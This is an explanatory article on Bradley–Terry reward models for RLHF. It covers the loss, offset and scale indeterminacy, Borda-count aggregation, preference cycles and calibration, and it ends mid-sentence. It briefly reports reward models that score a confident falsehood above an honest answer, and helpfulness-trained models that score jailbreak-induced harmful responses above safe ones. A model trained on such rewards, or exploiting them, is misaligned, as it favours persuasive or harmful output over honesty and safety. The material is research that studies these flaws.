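# What Bradley–Terry Reward Heads Learn from Pairwise Preferences

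## What is a Bradley–Terry reward head, and how is it trained?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers use the score in place of human judgement when they train a language model. Most reward models are language models in which the layer that predicts the next word has been replaced with a *scalar reward head*, a linear layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. Developers train the head and the model beneath it on pairs of responses where somebody preferred one response to the other. The loss function is based on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is why the head is called a Bradley–Terry reward head. The whole procedure, from collecting preferences to training a language model to produce high-scoring responses, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

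### Comparing instead of grading

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a system in training makes far more attempts than people can judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so direct feedback would take too much human time. They instead fitted a reward function to a small set of human judgements and used it to calculate the remaining rewards.

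In one study, people chose the better of two behaviours instead of giving numerical grades. In some domains they found comparisons easier to give, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that people's numerical scores are inconsistent. One reader may give an answer 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, though both would pick the same answer out of two.

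Comparisons are noisy too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

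A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. One machine-written summary includes the date and his question about what to bring; another also includes the cycle ride there and his nerves. A labeller reads the post and two such summaries and picks the better one. Bai and colleagues collected their pairs in live chat, where a crowdworker saw two responses at every turn and continued with the more helpful and honest one. They also recorded how strong each preference was, but they discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others the same label in training, regardless of strength.

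Labellers can produce pairs with less effort by ranking several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

### From a language model to one number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, its layers compute a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer, called the unembedding, converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed the unembedding and trained the model to output a single number instead. Stiennon and colleagues describe the layer that outputs this number as a linear head with random starting weights.

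The head takes the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the response, or more exactly the last token that is not padding, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, specify. In the usual kind of language model each position receives information only from the text before it, so only the last position covers the prompt and the whole response. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y)$$

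where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h(x,y)$ the hidden state at the last token and $w$ a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts $w$ and also the language model that produces $h$.

The choice of starting model strongly affects how well a reward model performs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models under controlled conditions. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat reward models ten times larger built on Llama, which is consistent with Qwen's own strength in mathematics.

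### The probability and the loss

The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "winner"), $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores, the score gap, enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is

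$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the data.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the implied preference is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. At a gap of 2, the implied preference rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen score is $-(1-\sigma(\text{gap}))$, which is $-0.27$ at a gap of 1. The derivative with respect to the rejected score is $+0.27$. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force. The push is strongest when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

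| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Implied preference for the chosen response | Loss | Size of the push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training on a single pair could keep widening the gap indefinitely. Disagreement in the data can stop the gap from growing. If 73 of 100 near-identical pairs carry one label and 27 carry the opposite, then at a gap of 1 the majority pushes the gap up with a total strength of 73 × 0.27, the minority pushes it down with 27 × 0.73, and the two cancel.

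Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give three conditions that must hold for the formula to be correct: each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives it with some personal error, and the difference between an annotator's errors on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Gaussian errors instead give the older Thurstone model, which has a different curve. The logistic form is used largely because it fits well and is easy to compute, and none of these conditions was derived from observing annotators.

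Sun and colleagues also point to a large difference between the formula's original use and its use in reward modelling. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between language models, has ranked 130 models on more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. The reward model therefore has to infer every score from features that the response shares with others, which also lets it score text it has never seen. Because the head is linear, the gap between two scores equals $w^{\top}(h_w - h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the two responses, and training the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between those states.

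In practice, training is short. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. One pass over the data became standard, though eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained took two passes.

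### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward head is best-of-N sampling, in which developers draw N responses from a language model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, but the compute needed for each answer grows with N. Developers also use this selection to build training data, as Bai and colleagues did when they showed crowdworkers the top response, usually out of 16.

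Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes well-scored responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the starting model. The average difference between the two logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. Choices of β differ widely. Malik and colleagues used 0.05; Bai and colleagues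 used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group. The standard form subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For four responses, scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and has little effect on the middle two.

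### How researchers test reward models

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that the test has 358 items of general chat, 456 of harder chat, and 2,171 on reasoning and safety together. Leading models soon passed 90%, and the score became much less informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better results on seven newer benchmarks.

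RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than RewardBench, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers, and scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

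Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tasks, and benchmark score correlated with task performance at 0.87. Benchmark scores were much less predictive for PPO. Among 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and policy came from the same base model and had matching training prompts. Otherwise, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

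### Origins

Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper was about ranking by paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. In their experiments, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most tasks. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. Stiennon and colleagues left this assumption out of the loss they used three years later.

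Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to language models. Their setup already included a randomly initialized linear layer on the final embedding, PPO and a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues supported the approach by showing that people preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues, in the InstructGPT paper, extended the method from summaries to general instructions with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observes that the InstructGPT paper does not evaluate the reward model itself.

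### Where scalar heads stand in 2026

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this does not work for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and developers still use scalar heads for those. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward model in its RLHF stage. Fein and colleagues list other uses for reward models, including automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour) and filtering training data.

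The main alternative to a Bradley–Terry reward head is the generative reward model, which judges responses by writing text. *RRC* (2026) compares the two on the same preference data and the same 3-billion-parameter base model. The generative model ranked responses much better but brought only marginal gains when it supplied the score for reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 is the leading series of open scalar models. Its eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were all trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs, which the developers selected from a pool of 40 million using human labels and language-model judges. They credit the data for results such as the smallest model's average of 70.9 over seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2 of their earlier 27-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based 8B version scores 84.1, ahead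 of the 79.5 that Malik and colleagues report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge, and Fein and colleagues still found it at the top of the leaderboard in 2026. This 8B model's results are uneven, with 98.4 for staying on topic and 66.3 for precise instruction following. Other strong open scalar models are the Qwen-based 8B version from the same series, which scores 78.4, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scores 76.1.

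High benchmark accuracy does not establish what a reward model's score measures. *Rufus-Air* calls Bradley–Terry scores unbounded and noisy, and warns that the higher-scoring response is not always the better one. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other explains the Electoral College fluently but says there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538. The test labels the honest response as better, but their reward models scored the incorrect one much higher.

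The loss falls whenever the score of the chosen response in a labelled pair rises relative to that of the rejected one, whatever property of the text causes the rise. The loss has no term for truth or helpfulness, so the score may not measure either.

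## What do pairwise labels determine about the scores, and what do they leave open?

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, many different sets of scores fit the same labels equally well. Suppose a developer adds an amount $c(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to every score that a reward model gives:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

If we add an offset $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, the gap between two responses becomes $(r(x,y_w) + c(x)) - (r(x,y_l) + c(x))$, and the offset cancels. The loss, the pairwise accuracy and the best-of-N choice therefore stay the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons leave this offset undetermined no matter how many pairs are collected.

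A tax answer and a poem that both score 3 are therefore not necessarily equal in quality. The developer could add 5 to every poem's score without changing the loss, and the worst poem might then outscore the best tax answer.

Offsets cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that taking the median or minimum score is meaningless if each model has its own offset. Suppose one model scores two responses 10 and 9, and another scores them 1 and 3. The second model's score is lower for both responses, so taking the minimum ignores the first model.

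Comparisons between responses to different prompts would remove most of this freedom. If there were enough of them to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They also prove, under some assumptions about how quality varies, that raters would label cross-prompt pairs more accurately, because those pairs differ more in quality on average. Standard preference datasets contain only same-prompt pairs.

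### What fixes the offset in practice

The loss gradients for the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so training does not directly move their average. If each prompt had its own separately stored offset, training would leave it at its initial value. The same is true of a constant term in the reward head.

A real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training shifts the offsets as a side effect. Each pair changes the head's weights in proportion to $h_w - h_l$, the difference between the two responses' hidden states. If pairs about programming increase the weight on a feature that marks working code, scores rise for every response with that feature, including on prompts where both responses have it.

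*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much reward model scores differ between prompts. Six open reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, scored the responses in HelpSteer2, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in the human ratings of the same responses.

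These offsets still carry some information about quality. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer dataset and kept the 30% that each of six models scored highest. People had rated the selected responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's offset from twelve separately generated responses, subtracted it from the scores, and repeated the selection. The average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest fall for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a Bradley–Terry model. A likely reason is that features which separate good responses from bad ones within a prompt also do so, less reliably, between prompts.

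But the Bradley–Terry loss uses this information poorly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2 pairs. A model that learned to predict the ratings, including the average rating of each pair, selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley–Terry model selected.

Some developers fix the offset with an extra term in the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$, which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same term for a reward model that scores mathematical reasoning. The term makes the scores of different models easier to combine, but it sets the offset by convention, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both get an average near zero. The term also doesn't limit the gap between the two scores, since 5 and −5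 incur the same penalty as 1 and −1.

### What sets the scale

Multiplying every score by the same number does change the loss. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response A to response B, the average loss at a gap of $g$ is

$$-p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-g)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(g) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(g) = p$, which gives

$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is called the log-odds of the preference.

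| Share of raters who prefer A | Best gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Disagreement between raters therefore sets the unit of the scores. Sun and colleagues represent a rater's ability as a number that multiplies the difference in quality between two responses. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 unit. Raters with an ability of 1 choose A 73% of the time, and raters with an ability of 2 choose it 88% of the time. The score gap between A and B is then 1 in a dataset labeled by the first group and 2 in a dataset labeled by the second, even though the difference in quality is the same.

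When all the labels for a kind of pair agree, they don't limit the score gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If training adjusted the gap as its own parameter, in small steps at a constant learning rate, the gap would grow with the logarithm of training time, and going from 5 to 10 would take roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5. The final gap therefore depends on the learning rate and on when the developers stop training.

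A penalty on large scores gives the loss a definite minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores for this reason. When raters unanimously prefer one of two responses, the score gap that minimizes the loss is about 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001, so its size depends on the developer's choice of λ.

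Even where raters disagree, one scale may not suit every comparison. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits Chatbot Arena votes with one multiplier on the score gap for pairs of related language models and another for unrelated pairs. The multipliers still differed when each model could have a different score on each prompt topic. The topics were broad, so differences between prompts within a topic may explain part of the difference between the multipliers.

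### Inferring a probability from single labels

Developers rarely know what share of people prefer one response to the other, because a training pair usually has only one label. The observed rate for that pair is either 0% or 100%, so the reward model has to infer the probability from similar pairs. Opposing labels limit the score gap only if the model treats the pairs as alike. If it can tell them all apart, it can memorise each label and widen every gap. So the probability implied by a gap depends on which differences between pairs the model has learned to represent.

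*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices do not reveal which preference is stronger. The method therefore also uses the time people take to answer, since quick answers often mean strong preferences, and compares times only within a group, such as one rater's answers. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched Bradley–Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data.

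There is also evidence from real people, though not from judgements of text. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 31,854 decisions in which 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was.

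Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model can recover true score gaps despite such sparse labels. They assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, that a fixed set of $d$ numbers describes each response, that the preference probabilities vary smoothly with those numbers, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the error in the predicted probabilities goes to zero as the number of pairs $n$ grows, and the predicted score gaps converge to the true ones. If the two responses in each pair always share a prompt, the labels still don't determine the prompt offsets.

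The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the error shrinks as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where $s$ is larger for smoother preferences. With $s = 4$ and the 4,096-number hidden state common in models with 8 billion parameters, 26 million pairs reduce this factor by less than 2%. Real reward models may learn much faster than the bound implies, for example because text varies in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways, but the theorem does not establish that they do.

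The bound is also looser for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred. If p is the probability that one response is preferred, an error in p produces an error in the score gap that is roughly $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. This factor is 4 when p is 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar quality.

### When the order is enough

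Exact gaps matter less if developers only want to pick the best response. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if, whenever one response is truly better than another, it also has the higher score:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned score and $r$ is the true reward. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. For example, if true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 became scores of 0, 0.1 and 50, best-of-N would still choose the same response. On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss is only one option, and Sun and colleagues also propose an ordinary classifier that predicts, for each response separately, whether a rater chose it.

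The definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts. Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs can at best make the scores order-consistent within each prompt, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged but can reverse the order of any two responses to different prompts.

Sun and colleagues show that a model matching noisy labels closely enough will also order most responses correctly, if raters are right more often when the difference in quality is larger. But their proof requires the model to match more than 85% of labels. At the 72.6% agreement between labellers in the InstructGPT paper, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen labeller at most about 84% of the time. The proof therefore doesn't cover preference data like this, although the general idea may still hold.

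PPO with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between scores, not just their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different policies.

### When raters want different things

So far, we have treated disagreement as noise around a shared standard. People may also disagree because they want different things, but the loss is the same in both cases. A 60/40 split gives a score gap of 0.41 whether the majority cares a little or a lot.

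Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of them from high-income families. Most students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

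Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units per student, but 80% of the votes go against including the information, so the fitted gap is 1.39 in favour of leaving it out.

With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. The result follows from the loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. If raters compare every pair equally often, the loss is lowest where, for each response $a$,

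$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
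|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority of raters prefer A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because raters always prefer it to C. The gap between B's and A's scores implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but 55% actually prefer A. Without any comparisons involving C, A would score 0.20 higher than B.

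Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 45% and C's would rise to 50%. A would then rank first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive among the consequences of their result.

The Borda count works like an average of percentiles. It counts only where each rater places a response among all the responses, so very strong feelings lose much of their weight. This hurts the low-income students in the example, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. If the differences between raters act like the same kind of random noise for every response, the Borda count and average benefit give the same ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

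They used the data of Bai and colleagues, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, to test the effect of mixed standards. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness pairs scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness pairs and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Leaving out the helpfulness pairs would not have solved the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%.

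Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Cycles and inattentive raters

Some patterns of preference do not fit any set of scores. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the score gap in each pair is 0.405, the log-odds of 60%. The gaps add up, so the gap between A and C must be 0.81, and 69% should prefer A to C. If 60% prefer C to A instead, the preferences form a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

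Xing shows that the log-odds fit a set of scores exactly only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. He also shows that inattention can break this condition even when each rater has a consistent standard. In his model, the log-odds for a pair are

$$\ell = b + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, $a$ measures how much attention the pair gets, and $b$ is a habit such as choosing the first option. A 50/50 split may mean that the two responses are equally good. It may also mean that one contains a serious error that raters rarely notice, so that $\Delta$ is large but $a$ is close to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss gives both pairs a gap of zero.

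If attention were equally low for every pair, all the score gaps would shrink together and the ranking would stay the same. Uneven attention can reverse the ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily notice B's advantage over C but mostly miss A's advantage over either. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so B's score is about 0.12 higher than A's.

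Xing describes the fitted scores as a projection of the human log-odds. When the log-odds are small, the fit comes close to minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. The scores keep the part of the log-odds that gaps can represent and discard the cyclic part. The weights $\rho_{ij}$ make the result depend on which pairs the raters compared. In a version of the example with small log-odds in the same proportions, A overtakes B once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The developer's sampling of pairs can therefore change the ranking while every rater's preferences stay the same.

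A prompt with only two responses cannot contain a preference cycle, so in typical reward-model data such conflicts must arise between prompts, when pairs that involve the same features require incompatible changes to the shared weights.

Cycles appear in votes between whole language models, though the effect is small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. The excess weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and it could also come from pooling different prompts and voters. These votes are evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry model, but they don't show that inattention is the cause.

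A consistent rating habit creates no preference cycles. If raters always favour a familiar format by the same amount, the fitted score of each response is the attention multiplier times its quality, plus a bonus if it uses that format. The scores can then fit the labels perfectly even when the format bonus outweighs a real difference in quality.

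## Do score gaps match how often and how strongly people prefer a response?

A reward model is *calibrated* if the preference rates implied by its score gaps match people's actual choices on average. For example, if a model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time across all pairs with a gap of about 1.

Two reward models can be equally accurate but not equally well calibrated. Suppose both score the preferred response higher in the same 73 of 100 pairs. The first gives every pair a score gap of 1, which under Bradley–Terry predicts that the higher-scored response is preferred 73% of the time, so its predictions are right on average. The second gives every pair a gap of 4, which predicts 98%.

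### Measuring calibration on pairs

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the rate at which the predicted event happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{obs}(B_m) - \text{pred}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{pred}(B_m)$ is the average prediction in that bin, and $\text{obs}(B_m)$ is the observed rate there. An ECE of 0.05 means that predictions differ from observed rates by 5 percentage points on average. The second model above has an ECE of 0.25.

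*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes a problem with this calculation. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so if researchers predict whether the first response wins, the correct answer is yes for every pair. The observed rate is then 100% in every bin, and only a model that is always right and completely certain can reach an ECE of zero. The well-calibrated model above would get 0.39, because it predicts 73% for the 73 pairs it ranks correctly and 27% for the other 27, and both predictions count as too low.

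Shen and colleagues solve this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the outcome reversed the second time. The 27 wrongly ranked pairs then also appear with a prediction of 73% and a loss. The 73% bin now holds 73 wins and 27 losses, and the ECE is zero. An earlier method, which always uses the probability of the response with the higher score, gives the same ECE, but its predictions only run from 50% to 100% instead of from 0% to 100%.

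*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also tests each pair in both orders, which makes the plot of observed preference rates against predictions symmetric around 50%. The curve is flatter than the diagonal for an overconfident model, because people are more evenly split than the model predicts, and S-shaped for an underconfident one.

A low ECE can mislead. When each pair appears in both orders, a model that predicts 50% for everything has an ECE of zero but cannot tell good responses from bad ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, people might prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time in half of a bin's pairs and 56% of the time in the other half. The average is 73%, which matches the prediction for a score gap of 1, even though that prediction is wrong for every pair. Chance also shifts the observed rate, by 3 or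 4 points on average in a bin of 100 pairs with a true rate of 73%.

What ECE measures also depends on the test labels. RewardBench has one label per pair, and many of its pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, so nearly all careful readers would agree on which is better. For these pairs, a prediction of 73% can be a fair estimate of the model's chance of being right, but not of the share of people who prefer the higher-scored answer.

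### What the measurements found

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's early reward models were well calibrated when trained and tested only on helpfulness pairs. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score gap implied. This is possibly because the two kinds of labels push some scores in opposite directions, which would shrink the gaps even though a rater who judges by only one standard is fairly predictable.

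Shen and colleagues found much larger errors. They trained a reward model from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models produced both the responses and the rankings. The model's ECE on RewardBench was 0.183. When they trained the same kind of model with 30% of the labels randomly reversed, the ECE fell to 0.086.

*RewardUQ* reports lower errors, with ECE typically below 0.10 on RewardBench. Its researchers started with models from the Qwen3 family and Skywork-Reward-V2 and trained them for one pass on each of three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

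These results may be better than a developer would get from an ordinary reward head. The researchers first searched for good training settings on UltraFeedback and rejected any whose ECE on held-out pairs was above 0.05, so they had already selected for calibration. Most of their models also average several predictions, which come from 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, eight separately trained adapters, or 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off. The closest to an ordinary head is a Bayesian linear head, which has a single linear layer but also estimates how uncertain its weights are.

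| Study | Training labels | Test pairs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness only | People | Same kind of data | Good |
| Bai and colleagues, mixed data | People | Same kind of data | Slightly underconfident |
| Shen and colleagues | Language model | RewardBench | ECE 0.183 |
| Shen and colleagues, 30% of labels reversed | Language model, plus random errors | RewardBench | ECE 0.086 |
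| *RewardUQ* | Three datasets | RewardBench | ECE mostly below 0.10 |

There is also indirect evidence that researchers don't trust raw score gaps as probabilities. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated an open reward model before using it to estimate preference probabilities for datasets that lacked them. They needed these probabilities because the number of labels a company must inspect to tell a careful annotator from a careless one depends on how evenly people are split on each pair. But recalibration is a routine precaution and doesn't by itself show that the raw gaps were too large.

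A single score gap also doesn't show whether a predicted preference of 50% means that people are evenly split or that the model has too little data to predict their preference. The models in *RewardUQ* therefore give each score a range. If two responses score 1 and 0, and each score could plausibly be 0.5 higher or lower, the gap lies between 0 and 2 and the predicted preference between 50% and 88%. More labels for similar pairs could narrow this range but would not reduce disagreement between people.

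### Why some reward models are overconfident

The effect of reversed labels can be calculated. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response A and a random 30% of all labels are reversed, the share of labels that favour A becomes

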